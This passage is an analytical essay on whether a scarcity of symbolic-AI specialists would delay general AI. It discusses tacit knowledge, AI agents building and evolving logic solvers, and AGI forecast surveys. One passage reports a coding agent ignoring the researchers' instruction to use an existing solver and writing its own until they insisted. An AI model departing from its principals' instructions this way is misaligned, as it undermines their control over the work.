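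Grants and conferences may have reinforced the trend. *CCC at AAAS Panel Recap* (Gill, 2023) summarises a discussion among three AI researchers. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that researchers tend to follow fashions and that feedback from funding agencies then inflates the bubble. David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, said that major AI conferences used to invite only researchers with a paper on neural networks, although he had just attended one with a much wider range of papers. He also thought that published papers understate the dominance of neural networks, because companies do a lot of work that they never publish. These are the impressions of people who wanted more variety in AI research, but who had first-hand experience of how the field chooses papers and projects.

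Neural network researchers had once been the ones excluded. By the 1980s, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks, and researchers who worked on them were more at home in psychology, physics and electrical engineering. They built their own conference, which eventually became much larger than AAAI's. In 2011, the organiser of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to help select its papers, but few were interested.

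Companies also hire most new PhD graduates. In 2025, 61.4% of the 63 departments' graduates whose first jobs were known went into industry. The share was already 60.4% in 2020, so the LLM boom hardly changed it. High salaries presumably help explain why it is so large. Because the total number of graduates grew, universities may have gained people as well. The work that companies want done probably did change, and a graduate trained in logic who takes a job building LLMs leaves symbolic research but still has that training.

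Teaching has changed less than research. Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Is a House Divided* (2021) that symbolic AI was no longer "center stage" in academic programmes but was still an active area of research. Poole and Mackworth's 2023 textbook still starts students on facts, rules and forward chaining. Many computer scientists can therefore follow a simple logic program, but far fewer will have built a large one, which takes years of practice that a course can't provide.

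### Symbolic skills under other names

Some of the apparent decline is a change of vocabulary. Senator says that during the slumps known as AI winters, researchers avoided the term AI in their proposals and wrote about "decision support" or "optimization" instead. Companies that had sold expert systems in the 1980s called them "business logic" in the 1990s, and rules for automatically handling events became central to network security. A search for "expert systems" will miss almost all the people who did this work.

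Checking the design of computer chips is one of the most demanding uses of classical methods. Suppose an engineer designs a faster version of a circuit that combines two 64-bit numbers, and wants to be sure that it gives the same answers as the original. There are 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test. The engineer can instead write a logical formula that can be true only if the two circuits disagree on some input, and give it to a satisfiability solver.

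The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out everything that follows, much as the wiring program derived that light 2 was on. If it reaches a contradiction, it backs up and records a new rule to avoid repeating the mistake. When it has ruled out every possibility, it has proved that the circuits always agree. People who design such solvers have the skills in logic and search that premise 4 is about, though their employers may think of them as chip engineers.

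Operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, overlaps with AI in a similar way. A program that assigns crews to flights must follow rules about rest periods and home airports while keeping costs low. It can discard a whole group of schedules if it can show that all of them would cost more than one it has already found. Stockfish's alpha-beta pruning relies on similar reasoning. Haigh notes that by the early 2000s, research on such problems in AI journals was producing techniques widely useful in industry.

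Database specialists use related methods every day. A user states what information they want, and the database program searches for an efficient way to find it, so somebody has to design both the formal language and the search. Proof assistants have brought in people from outside computing. The mathematicians who wrote Lean's library had to express definitions and theorems precisely enough for a program to check, which amounts to knowledge representation.

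The history of neural networks shows how much expertise can survive outside a field's main institutions. The ideas behind their revival after 2012 came largely from groups in Toronto, Montreal, New York and Lugano rather than the old centres of AI at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. A survey of leading AI departments in 1985 would have found few people who knew how to train a network, and would have missed a small community, mostly elsewhere, that was about to publish the training method that the later success depended on.

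These neighbouring fields preserve some symbolic skills better than others. Solvers, schedulers and proof checkers have paying customers or enthusiastic users, so people still learn to build them. The one large project to write down common sense in formal logic, Cyc, has been mostly closed, and its founder died in 2023. A chip engineer knows how to prove that two circuits are equivalent, but has no particular training in how to express in logic that a melted statue is no longer a statue. If general AI needs better solvers, the pool of experts is much larger than a count of symbolic AI researchers would suggest, but it may be very small if general AI needs a successor to Cyc.

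## Would a shortage of specialists delay general AI?

Premise 5 holds that without people trained in classical methods, the symbolic parts of general AI will come late or not at all. A shortage of such people alone doesn't establish this. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the rest of general AI is ten years away and a well-staffed field could build the symbolic parts in four. If the shortage doubled that time to eight years, general AI would still arrive in ten, but if it tripled the time to twelve, general AI would arrive two years late. The delay therefore depends on how hard the missing skill is to replace, as well as on how few people have it.

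AI researchers have worried about a shortage before. Senator recalls articles from the mid-1980s implying that qualified AI scientists were scarce and could choose among many eager sponsors. Demand for them collapsed when the expert-systems boom ended.

### Knowledge that documents leave out

Some knowledge of symbolic AI is explicit, meaning that people have written it down in textbooks, published algorithms and open-source solvers. Some is tacit, meaning that the people who have it can't fully put it into words. Others learn it by practice, usually alongside someone who already has it. Riding a bicycle is the standard example of tacit knowledge.

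*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If a generation of designers retired without training successors, the documents would survive, but later designers would have to reinvent part of the skill.

MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines* includes a version of a study based on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. MacKenzie reports that American designers used programs of up to a million lines to predict how a bomb would behave. The programs left out some of the physics, so designers still had to judge which predictions to trust. A newcomer with the right scientific background took about five years to become useful, and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put all the designers' knowledge into a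 classified textbook and couldn't, because it was "too dynamic". In the late 1980s, the United States had about fifty good designers by one estimate and seventy by another.

The Soviet bomb project is a test of how far a team can get with documents alone. In 1945 the physicist and Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs passed on a detailed description of the first American bomb, and the Soviet team set out to copy it. Although the work had Stalin's highest priority, it took four years, slightly longer than the American project. Officials questioned why the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, needed the 70 people he asked for, but he ended up needing many times that number. His scientists had to repeat the American calculations and experiments, and his engineers had to find their own way of casting large, uniform blocks of high explosive.

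The missing skill doesn't account for all of these four years, because the Soviet Union also had to build an industry to produce plutonium. MacKenzie acknowledges that some of the designers interviewed were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress that computers could not replace their experience. He also gives three reasons why recreating a lost skill might be easier than inventing it: later builders know that the task is possible, related industries teach some of the same skills, and a cruder design might be good enough.

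### Why solvers are easier to recover than bombs

All three reasons apply to symbolic AI. It is well known that solvers work, companies that check chip designs keep people in practice, and a general AI might get by with a mediocre planner.

Software is also easier to reproduce than a bomb. A solver's source code contains every step that the computer has to carry out, whereas a drawing of a bomb leaves out how to cast the explosive. Anyone can make a perfect copy of the code and run it. Existing solvers would go on working even if everyone who designs them retired.

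Solvers are also far easier to test than nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests were expensive and politically sensitive, and designers couldn't put measuring instruments where they most wanted them, because the bomb wouldn't have worked. A programmer who inherits a solver can change one line, run it on thousands of problems overnight and inspect any step that looks odd. The programmer can relearn much of what the original author learned by trial and error, in the same way but faster.

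But source code usually doesn't record the designs its author tried and abandoned, or how to phrase a problem so that the solver finishes in an hour instead of a year. Losing the specialists would therefore do little harm to users of existing solvers, but it would make solvers harder to modify and new kinds much harder to design. DEC had this sort of trouble with XCON. Cyc is more like the weapons laboratories, because few outsiders have ever worked on it.

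### How neural-network research survived

The best counterexample to premise 5 is the history of neural networks, which a few groups kept working on until the rest of the field became interested. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto was one of the most important. Hinton told CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. Canada's national research council for science and engineering also funded him. According to CIFAR, the programme he joined contributed to knowledge representation as well, so it was not limited to neural networks.

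Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, reports that in 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to fund a programme on neural computation and perception, which Hinton led for ten years. Sandusky names eleven of its early members, including Yann LeCun. A year later the programme held its first summer school, a week in Toronto for 28 students. The school has since had more than 2,700 alumni.

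This is the institute's own account of its success, and it leaves out groups elsewhere, such as the one in Lugano. Still, it gives a sense of how much support helped to preserve a skill the whole industry now depends on: fellowships, research grants and a programme for about a dozen scattered researchers.

Neural network research recovered slowly before 2012 and quickly afterwards. Twenty-five years passed between Hinton's move to Canada and the image-recognition contest of 2012, and much of that time was spent finding better methods and waiting for enough data and fast enough chips. After the contest, the field grew so quickly that a shortage of teachers can't have held it back for long. If symbolic methods proved essential tomorrow, they might recover just as quickly, because the need would already be obvious. But if someone still had to discover how to use them, the recovery might be as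 slow as it was for neural networks before 2012.

Neural networks are also a biased example, since people study their history because the technique survived. If a technique had disappeared with its last practitioner, probably no one would have written its history. Nobody knows whether the breakthrough would have come sooner if a thousand people had been working on neural networks in the 1990s.

More than a dozen people still work on solvers. CRIL (2026), a computer science laboratory in northern France, reports that 18 people or teams submitted solvers to that year's competition for pseudo-Boolean problems, in which yes-or-no choices carry numerical weights. Four of the teams were new. But some specialisms have very few researchers. At the 2026 competition for satisfiability solvers, only one system qualified for the track that used 800 processor cores, according to KIT (2026), the German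 institute whose researchers entered it.

### Who built AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Machine-learning researchers led the work on both systems. The AlphaGeometry paper's lead author, Trieu Trinh, developed the system while he was a doctoral student at New York University. His team built its engine on a method of exhaustive geometric deduction that Shang-Ching Chou, Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang had published in 2000. A team from another field took a method from the literature and extended it, as one would expect if the important knowledge were explicit.

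AlphaProof's lead author, Thomas Hubert, had worked on AlphaGo Zero, but his co-authors included Oliver Nash and Bhavik Mehta, mathematicians who had written parts of Lean's library. DeepMind evidently wanted people with practical experience of Lean, although the language and its library are free and well documented. It needed only a few of them in a large team.

It also relied on the several hundred people, most of them volunteers, who have contributed to the library without being hired by it. Experienced members review each addition and suggest improvements, so newcomers learn by having their work corrected. The discussion takes place in public and in writing, which preserves some knowledge that would otherwise go unrecorded.

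DeepMind needed few specialists for AlphaProof partly because volunteers had already built Lean's library of formalized mathematics. AlphaProof is therefore weak evidence of how many specialists a project would need in a field without a comparable library, such as common sense.

### LeCun and signs of renewed demand

If companies come to want symbolic skills, higher pay and more jobs should lead more people to learn them. Gary Marcus saw a sign of this in January 2026, when Yann LeCun took a post at Logical Intelligence, a San Francisco company working on reasoning and on software with provable guarantees. In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, Marcus called the move a complete "180" and compared the company's plans to a hybrid AI design he published in 2020.

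LeCun, by contrast, said in a press release from Logical Intelligence (2026) that his opinion "has always been" that reasoning should be an optimisation problem. He favours energy-based models, which give every possible answer a score, called the energy. Answers that fit better have lower energy, and the system searches for the answer with the lowest. In sudoku, for example, the energy could be the number of repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes, so a correct solution would score zero.

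The method is close to classical search when the score is hand-written, like this one, but it need not contain any explicit rules if a neural network has learned the score. Marcus and LeCun may therefore be describing the same system in different terms, and the press release doesn't give enough detail to tell whether they are.

LeCun chairs Logical Intelligence's research board but has kept his other jobs as executive chair of AI Labs, another AI company, and as a professor at New York University. The release names a prize-winning topologist as head of mathematics and a champion programmer as head of AI, but describes nobody as a specialist in symbolic AI. The company sells a tool that writes code with machine-checkable proofs, which suggests that some customers want formal guarantees. Unfilled jobs or rising salaries for solver designers would be better evidence that companies are competing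 for this scarce skill.

### Can AI write a solver?

Companies would need fewer specialists if AI could do their work. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) tried to build a solver without writing any code themselves, using Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. They chose a type of solver that combines satisfiability with reasoning about equality. For example, given the statements a = b, b = c and f(a) ≠ f(c), a plain satisfiability solver treats them as three unrelated statements that could all be true. The new solver also has to deduce that a = c and therefore f(a) = f(c), which contradicts the third statement.

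The finished program solved 7,468 test problems, compared with 7,500 for z3 and 7,494 for cvc5, two mature solvers built by specialists. It was often slower than they were, and it handled only one of the many kinds of reasoning they support.

The agent had a good deal of expert help. Janota and Olšák chose the algorithm and gave the agent the paper that describes it. They noticed that the first version couldn't handle "and" and "or", and had the agent fix it. They also told it to use CaDiCaL, an existing satisfiability solver, but it wrote a crude solver of its own and switched only when they insisted. To find mistakes, the agent generated random problems and compared its answers with those of an established solver, so even the testing relied on earlier work by specialists.

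The agent also showed some ingenuity. One set of problems contains a chain of variables, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>, and so on, with two possible routes from each to the next. Both routes make the neighbours equal, so the two ends of the chain must be equal. A person sees this quickly, but the solver was trying every combination of routes, and the number of combinations doubles with each link. The researchers, who were experts, identified this problem and asked the agent to fix it. The agent made the solver look for equalities that hold on both routes and add them as facts at the start. The solver then solved these problems instantly.

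The agent did much worse at producing proofs that Lean could check. With its preprocessing switched on, 285 of 4,169 attempts succeeded (about 7%), though none of the proofs was wrong. Lean has commands that fill in easy steps automatically, but the agent kept giving them steps that were too hard. Janota and Olšák had trouble explaining which steps were easy enough, a kind of judgement that people find hard to put into words. For the chain problems, they finally wrote an example proof themselves, and the agent learned to follow its pattern. A newer model might need less of this teaching.

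### Improving what specialists have already built

AI can also start from the best existing solvers. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave agents running on Claude models five open-source satisfiability solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 rounds, one agent planned changes, another rewrote the code, and hundreds of computers tested the result for speed and correctness. The best version solved 347 problems from the 2025 competition, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same machines. The agents had never seen the 2025 problems. However, the researchers ran the comparison themselves, and it was not an official result.

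People wrote the agents' initial rules for tasks such as planning, programming and checking. Without these rules, the agents consistently did worse because they made erratic, unproductive changes. The rules contained only simple knowledge of the subject, which suggests that a few specialists could direct a lot of automated work. But Yu and colleagues say the project was possible only because people had spent nearly three decades designing solvers and sharing their code.

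Planning is a more recent example, and a task at which LLMs had been weak. To find the shortest plan, a planner needs a way to estimate how many steps remain, and the estimate must never be too high. Researchers call such an estimate admissible. Suppose the planner has found a ten-step plan and is considering another that has used six steps so far. If it estimates that five more are needed, it will abandon the second plan, even if three would have been enough and the plan would have taken only nine steps.

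In November 2025, *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* found that leading LLMs still struggled to write admissible estimates for a delivery problem. It also describes LLM-written programs that used only one vehicle in a fleet. By October 2026, agents in *LeanPlan* had written an estimate for each of thirteen kinds of planning problem, along with a Lean proof that it was admissible. With these estimates, the planner solved more problems overall than Scorpion, a leading planner for finding shortest plans. The two studies set different tasks, so they don't measure the rate of improvement, but the proofs make the later result easier to trust.

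A proof also lets someone who knows little about planning rely on the agent's work, within limits. *LeanPlan* covers only problems in which all actions are weighted equally, and its guarantee depends on people having correctly defined the planning language's meaning in Lean. No proof checks that definition, just as no proof checks an LLM's translation of a mathematical problem into Lean.

In each of these cases, the agent could run a program to check whether it had succeeded. The specialists mostly had to decide what the program should check. That takes fewer people than writing all the code, but they need to be good at it, because if they make a mistake, the agent will solve the wrong problem.

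### When a shortage would still cause delay

A shortage would matter most if general AI needed a new kind of symbolic part, such as a successor to Cyc. Developers of better solvers could build on a large stock of existing code and recruit from neighbouring fields. Developers of a successor to Cyc could do neither, and no test suite can establish that a program represents the everyday world correctly. It might be just as hard to recruit people to build what Colelough hopes for, a way for a system to monitor its own thinking, since nobody has yet built one that works in every domain.

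The length of the delay also depends on when developers discover that they need such a part. If they learn early, they can train people while the rest of the work continues. But suppose neural networks seem sufficient until a year before general AI is due, then stall on a problem that only specialists can fix. If those specialists take five years to train, as weapons designers did, training them would delay general AI by four years, not counting the time needed to build the missing part.

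For the shortage to cause a delay, AI would also have to remain bad at the specialists' work while becoming good at nearly everything else. This could happen because abilities develop unevenly. The agent that implemented a published algorithm for equality also failed at first to simplify the statement s = s, which is always true. But designing a formal language is an intellectual task, so a general AI could by definition do it about as well as a person. The shortage can therefore delay only the first general AI, and only if earlier systems can't do enough of the specialists' work to make it possible.

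## How views on symbolic AI enter forecasts of general AI

Few people who publish a date for general AI say whether they expect it to need symbolic methods. Their views on this still affect the date by shaping how they answer surveys, how far they think each branch of AI has come, and whether they expect a trend to continue.

### What AI researchers told the AAAI

The most widely quoted figures come from a survey in AAAI's *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. The main affiliation was academic for 67% of respondents and corporate research for 19%. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and slightly over 55%, or about 260 people, chose reasoning.

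Respondents to one question estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques needed to reach human-level reasoning. Of these, 61.8% said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less. Apparently nobody gave a figure between 25% and 50%, so the form probably offered a few fixed choices. If so, 37% chose exactly half, an easy answer for anyone who thinks symbolic and other methods both matter but can't work out a proportion.

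It isn't clear how anyone could work out what percentage of a system is symbolic. AlphaGeometry's symbolic and probabilistic parts, for example, take up most of its running time but do little of the arithmetic, so someone who knew the system thoroughly could put it in either the "50% or more" group or the "25% or less" group. The majority is also only about 160 people, a third of those who took the survey.

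The figure is harder to interpret because only 23.7% thought that a process must use a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning, and only 37.4% thought it must guarantee correct results. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38% wanted half or more of the techniques to be symbolic but didn't think reasoning requires a formal system and a solver. Some may have been thinking of something looser than classical AI, such as a model that writes out its steps.

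On a separate question in the survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing AI was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The question was about current AI approaches, though Scientific American described it as being about neural networks alone. By March 2025 those approaches already included hybrids such as AlphaProof. The answers predate the natural-language olympiad gold medals and GPT-5's planning results, so some respondents might answer differently now.

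### What else could be missing

A researcher who doubts that current approaches will be enough may think something other than symbolic AI is missing. The Decoder mentions long-term planning, continual learning and a basic understanding of the real world. Continual learning means learning from experience after training. An employee who learns in March how a customer likes to receive invoices will still know in June, but an LLM's weights normally stay fixed, so it has to rely on notes. Either a symbolic database or a network whose weights kept changing could store such facts.

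A world model, which predicts what will happen next and how actions would change it, could also be either hand-written or learned. Cyc's axioms about statues and first steps are a hand-written world model, while a network that has learned to predict the next moments of a video contains a learned one. Two researchers could therefore agree that AI needs a better world model but disagree about symbolic AI.

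*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six gaps: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones) is a long-standing topic in classical AI. Solvers and proof checkers can help with reliability, and Mao's picture system suggests that symbolic parts can reduce the data a system needs. Learning from video has little to do with classical methods. The essay's claim that LLMs have made no progress on any of the six is hard to reconcile with their improvement at planning.

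The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI makes a rival proposal. It argues that text leaves out the ordinary knowledge that everyone takes for granted, and that an agent can get this knowledge only by interacting with the world. Lenat started from the same gap but concluded that people should fill it with axioms. In the report's survey, 31% of respondents answered the questions on embodiment, and 75% of those agreed that it was important for the future of AI research.

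The word "current" is also ambiguous. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* defines current methods as techniques that are already known and involve no "qualitatively new ideas". By that definition, an LLM connected to a classical planner is a current method, so someone might think current methods are enough because they include symbolic AI. The AAAI report lists among its unanswered questions whether general AI will need breakthroughs beyond both LLMs and traditional symbolic reasoning.

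### Veres's argument for a probability near zero

Veres went directly from a view about symbols to a probability. The Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation, had offered a prize for essays that might change its forecasts, which included a 20% chance of general AI by January 2043. Veres thought the figure should be close to zero, and summarised the reasons in *My argument against AGI*:

1. Most theories of thinking treat it as classical symbol processing. Good old-fashioned AI made the same assumption and failed.
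2. Advocates of neural networks infer from the networks' success that human intelligence is not symbolic. They expect networks to go further than symbolic AI because networks resemble the brain.
3. But networks also write correct Python. By the same inference, Python would not be a symbolic system, which is plainly false, because its grammar consists of explicit rules that people wrote.
4. So a network's success at a task reveals nothing about the human ability behind it.
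5. There is therefore no scientific reason to expect networks to get closer to general intelligence than symbolic AI did.
6. Hybrids are no better off. Their supporters want a new, non-classical kind of symbolic system, and nobody has shown that it would work.

The Python example is a good answer to the inference in step 2. A network can produce the output of a rule-based system whether or not it contains the rules, so its output alone doesn't settle how people think. But step 5 doesn't follow, because a network could do a lawyer's job even if it were a poor model of the mind. Most people who expect networks to improve base that view on what networks can already do, not on their resemblance to the brain.

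Even if step 5 were right, it wouldn't justify a probability near zero. Someone who knows nothing about a coin has no reason to expect heads, but shouldn't bet heavily against it. Veres points out that a paper from 1960 quoted a US Air Force prediction of such machines by 1980. That failed prediction is a good reason to distrust confident claims about when such machines will arrive, including the claim that they never will.

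One reader of the post asked why the coming success of neurosymbolic approaches should make anyone expect that general AI won't happen. If the symbolic part is missing, adding it should bring general AI closer. In an earlier essay, Veres had agreed that combining neural and symbolic methods could produce very powerful systems. The pessimism therefore depends on step 6, and the hybrid systems that already solve olympiad problems are evidence against that step, at least in mathematics.

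The earlier essay also used a feature of Python as a test case. Since version 3.8, programmers have been able to name a value in the middle of a condition with `:=`. A model trained only on older code has had no examples of this syntax, while a person can look it up in the published grammar. Veres took this to show an ability that only classical systems have. But a developer can put the grammar in the model's prompt. Experiments can test whether the model then follows it, and newer LLMs have done well with unfamiliar rules on ARC-AGI-2 and the disguised planning problems. Veres also relied on the networks' weakness at planning, which has since shrunk a great deal.

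### Asking specialists how far their field has come

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, wanted a forecasting method that depended less on guesses about the future. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) suggests asking people with 20 years in a branch of AI how much of the distance to human-level ability that branch has covered in that time. His own answer, for work on probability, was 5–10%. If progress continued at that rate, the remaining distance would take another 380 years at 5% or 180 years at 10%.

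Hanson kept asking experts at conferences and other meetings until 2017. The table gives some of the answers, collected in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014).

| Expert | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray Shanahan | knowledge representation | 10% | steady |
| Melanie Mitchell | analogical reasoning | 5% | steady |
| Francesca Rossi | constraint reasoning | 10% | slowing |
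| Boi Faltings | constraint satisfaction | past human level before the period began | not given |
| Claire Cardie | natural language | 20% | not given |
| Henry Kautz | natural language | 10% | speeding up |
| Aaron Dollar | robotic grasping | under 1% | speeding up |

The answers on constraint satisfaction show how much a specialist's estimate depends on what they take the task to be. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in sudoku or a school timetable. Faltings thought computers had passed people at this by the early 1990s, and Kautz agreed that they were superhuman. Rossi, whose subfield is closely related, thought it had covered only a tenth of the distance. They may disagree because a solver easily beats people once somebody has written down the conditions, but working out the conditions is much harder.

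Symbolic AI affects the forecast through the choice of subfields. Hanson reasons that a broadly capable AI needs human-level ability in most of them. If knowledge representation is included, Shanahan's answer implies that it will reach human level in about 2192. But knowledge representation is partly a method, and a machine might acquire the same knowledge without it. General AI does need natural language, but the problem with that forecast is that it assumes steady progress. Cardie's 2013 answer of 20% implies human level in about 2093, yet within about ten years LLMs were writing fluent essays and answering questions on almost any subject.

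The result also depends heavily on who is surveyed. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied Hanson's calculation to his own sample and to a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. It assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

| Group | Number of responses | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 |
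| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |

AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, so veterans average it with many slow years, or that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. The 2016 survey included only machine-learning researchers and nobody from knowledge representation. It therefore missed an important part of the work if general AI needs that field, but if it doesn't, Hanson's sample gave weight to a field that won't delay general AI.

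The biggest weakness of the long forecast is that it extrapolates progress in a straight line. A machine whose ability doubled every year and reached human level after 20 years would be only a tenth of the way there after 16 years and eight months. Researchers' inputs have grown roughly exponentially too. If computing power for AI rose a thousandfold during the 20 years that Hanson's experts had in mind, then 372 more years at the same rate would multiply it by about 10<sup>56</sup>. No physical computer could supply that much, so the forecast depends on growth that can't happen.

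Estimates of how far a field has come can also shrink as it advances. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each success teaches researchers more about what human-level AI involves, so the goal appears farther away. Someone who has covered 10 miles of an expected 100, and then learns that the journey is 200 miles long, will lower their estimate of progress from 10% to 5% even though they haven't lost any ground.

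In 2019 Hanson still thought human-level AI was a century or more away. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him with Robert Long, reports that Hanson was particularly interested in how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few big improvements rather than many small ones. The case for symbolic expertise implies very lumpy progress, with neural networks stalling until somebody adds the missing part. If progress comes mostly from small improvements, no single method would change the date much.

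### Extending a trend

Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* treats Hanson's survey as a way of extrapolating from past capabilities. It contrasts this with reasoning from first principles, which considers factors such as the computing power of the brain, the data available for training, and how hard it is to tell a system whether it has done a task well. Symbolic tools make that feedback easier to give for proofs but not for hiring decisions, so a forecaster who reasons from first principles might expect AI to master mathematics long before management without taking any position on how networks reason.

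The AI Futures Project makes forecasts by extending trends. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. They define it as an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The simplest version of their model uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. It assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The full model is more detailed, and the group also bases estimates on company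 revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete.

Nothing in this calculation represents a missing ingredient, but it doesn't assume that neural networks are enough by themselves, because uplift measures how useful the whole product is, including the harness and any solvers that developers connect to it. The model assumes only that developers will keep finding whatever the next doubling requires at about the same pace. The trend continues if they need a planner and can download one, but it breaks if they need ten years of research into a new kind of symbolic system.

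The forecasters adjust the model's results to allow for surprises. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Halstead's reasons included unknown problems and the possibility that poor judgement or misaligned goals will limit what AI can do for a company. Lifland moves the forecast later to account for unknown flaws in the model and shortages of data. An earlier adjustment of this kind moved one of Lifland's medians from December 2028 to 2030, and Lifland now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

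None of them adjusts specifically for symbolic AI, though anyone who finds premise 3 plausible could make a further reduction at the same point. That reduction would matter more for general AI than for the Automated Coder. Software engineers can test a program by running it, so AI gets clear feedback on code. A smooth trend in coding might not carry over to work without such feedback. The group's term for general AI is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", meaning AI that is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown that governments impose.

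### Current forecasts and what they define

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much to run as the human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median of 2047.

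Newspapers tend to leave out the condition when they report these forecasts. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 20% by 2039, although the median of the panelists' individual products could differ somewhat.

The definition of general AI can change a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. For all occupations becoming fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. A machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap probably comes more from the wording than from beliefs about technology. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that different participants answered the two questions and that earlier surveys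 had shown the same pattern.

| Forecasters | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AGI as above, if it comes before 2100 | median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | the same | median 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | all occupations fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |
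| Halstead, 2026 | Automated Coder, which falls short of AGI | 60% by January 2030 |

None of these definitions mentions a method. A neural network with a hand-built planner inside it would count as general AI if it performed well enough, so a forecaster can think symbolic parts are essential and still predict an early date. In the same round of its survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what would enable or block AGI by 2040. That is closer to a question about methods, but the institute's published highlights focus on dates and effects.

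Forecast dates have moved surprisingly little even though the leading methods have changed. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) describe an expert survey from 2012 and 2013 that gave a median date of around 2040 to 2050 for high-level machine intelligence. Those experts answered before LLMs existed, and some before neural networks dominated computer vision. The survey's definition and sample differed from those of the 2026 panel, so the similar dates may be a coincidence. They may also mean that many people choose a date a few decades away without working out which methods would get there.

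*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that an earlier question asked panelists what percentage of the panel would judge progress to be slow, moderate or rapid by the end of 2030. The Institute then presented the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the others to call it rapid. The 2026 question about AGI does ask for a probability, but it is the probability that a majority of the panel will reach a given verdict.

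### Two worked examples with invented numbers

The probabilities below are made up, and serve only to show how a view about methods changes a forecast. Suppose that general AI has a 0.8 chance of arriving by 2035 if current methods are enough, and a 0.2 chance if they aren't. Someone who thinks there is a 0.24 chance that they are enough should calculate

0.24 × 0.8 + 0.76 × 0.2 = 0.34

Someone who puts that chance at 0.8 should calculate

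0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The two people disagree only about whether current methods are enough, yet one forecast is twice the other. The gap would be much smaller if a missing part were easy to find and add. For example, if general AI had a 0.6 chance of arriving by 2035 even when current methods fall short, their forecasts would be 0.65 and 0.76.

In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling would work. That figure is the share of people who were doubtful, not the probability that scaling will fail. If each doubter saw a 20% chance that scaling would work, and everyone else saw a 70% chance, their average would be 32%, which is higher than the 24% implied by treating the share as a probability.

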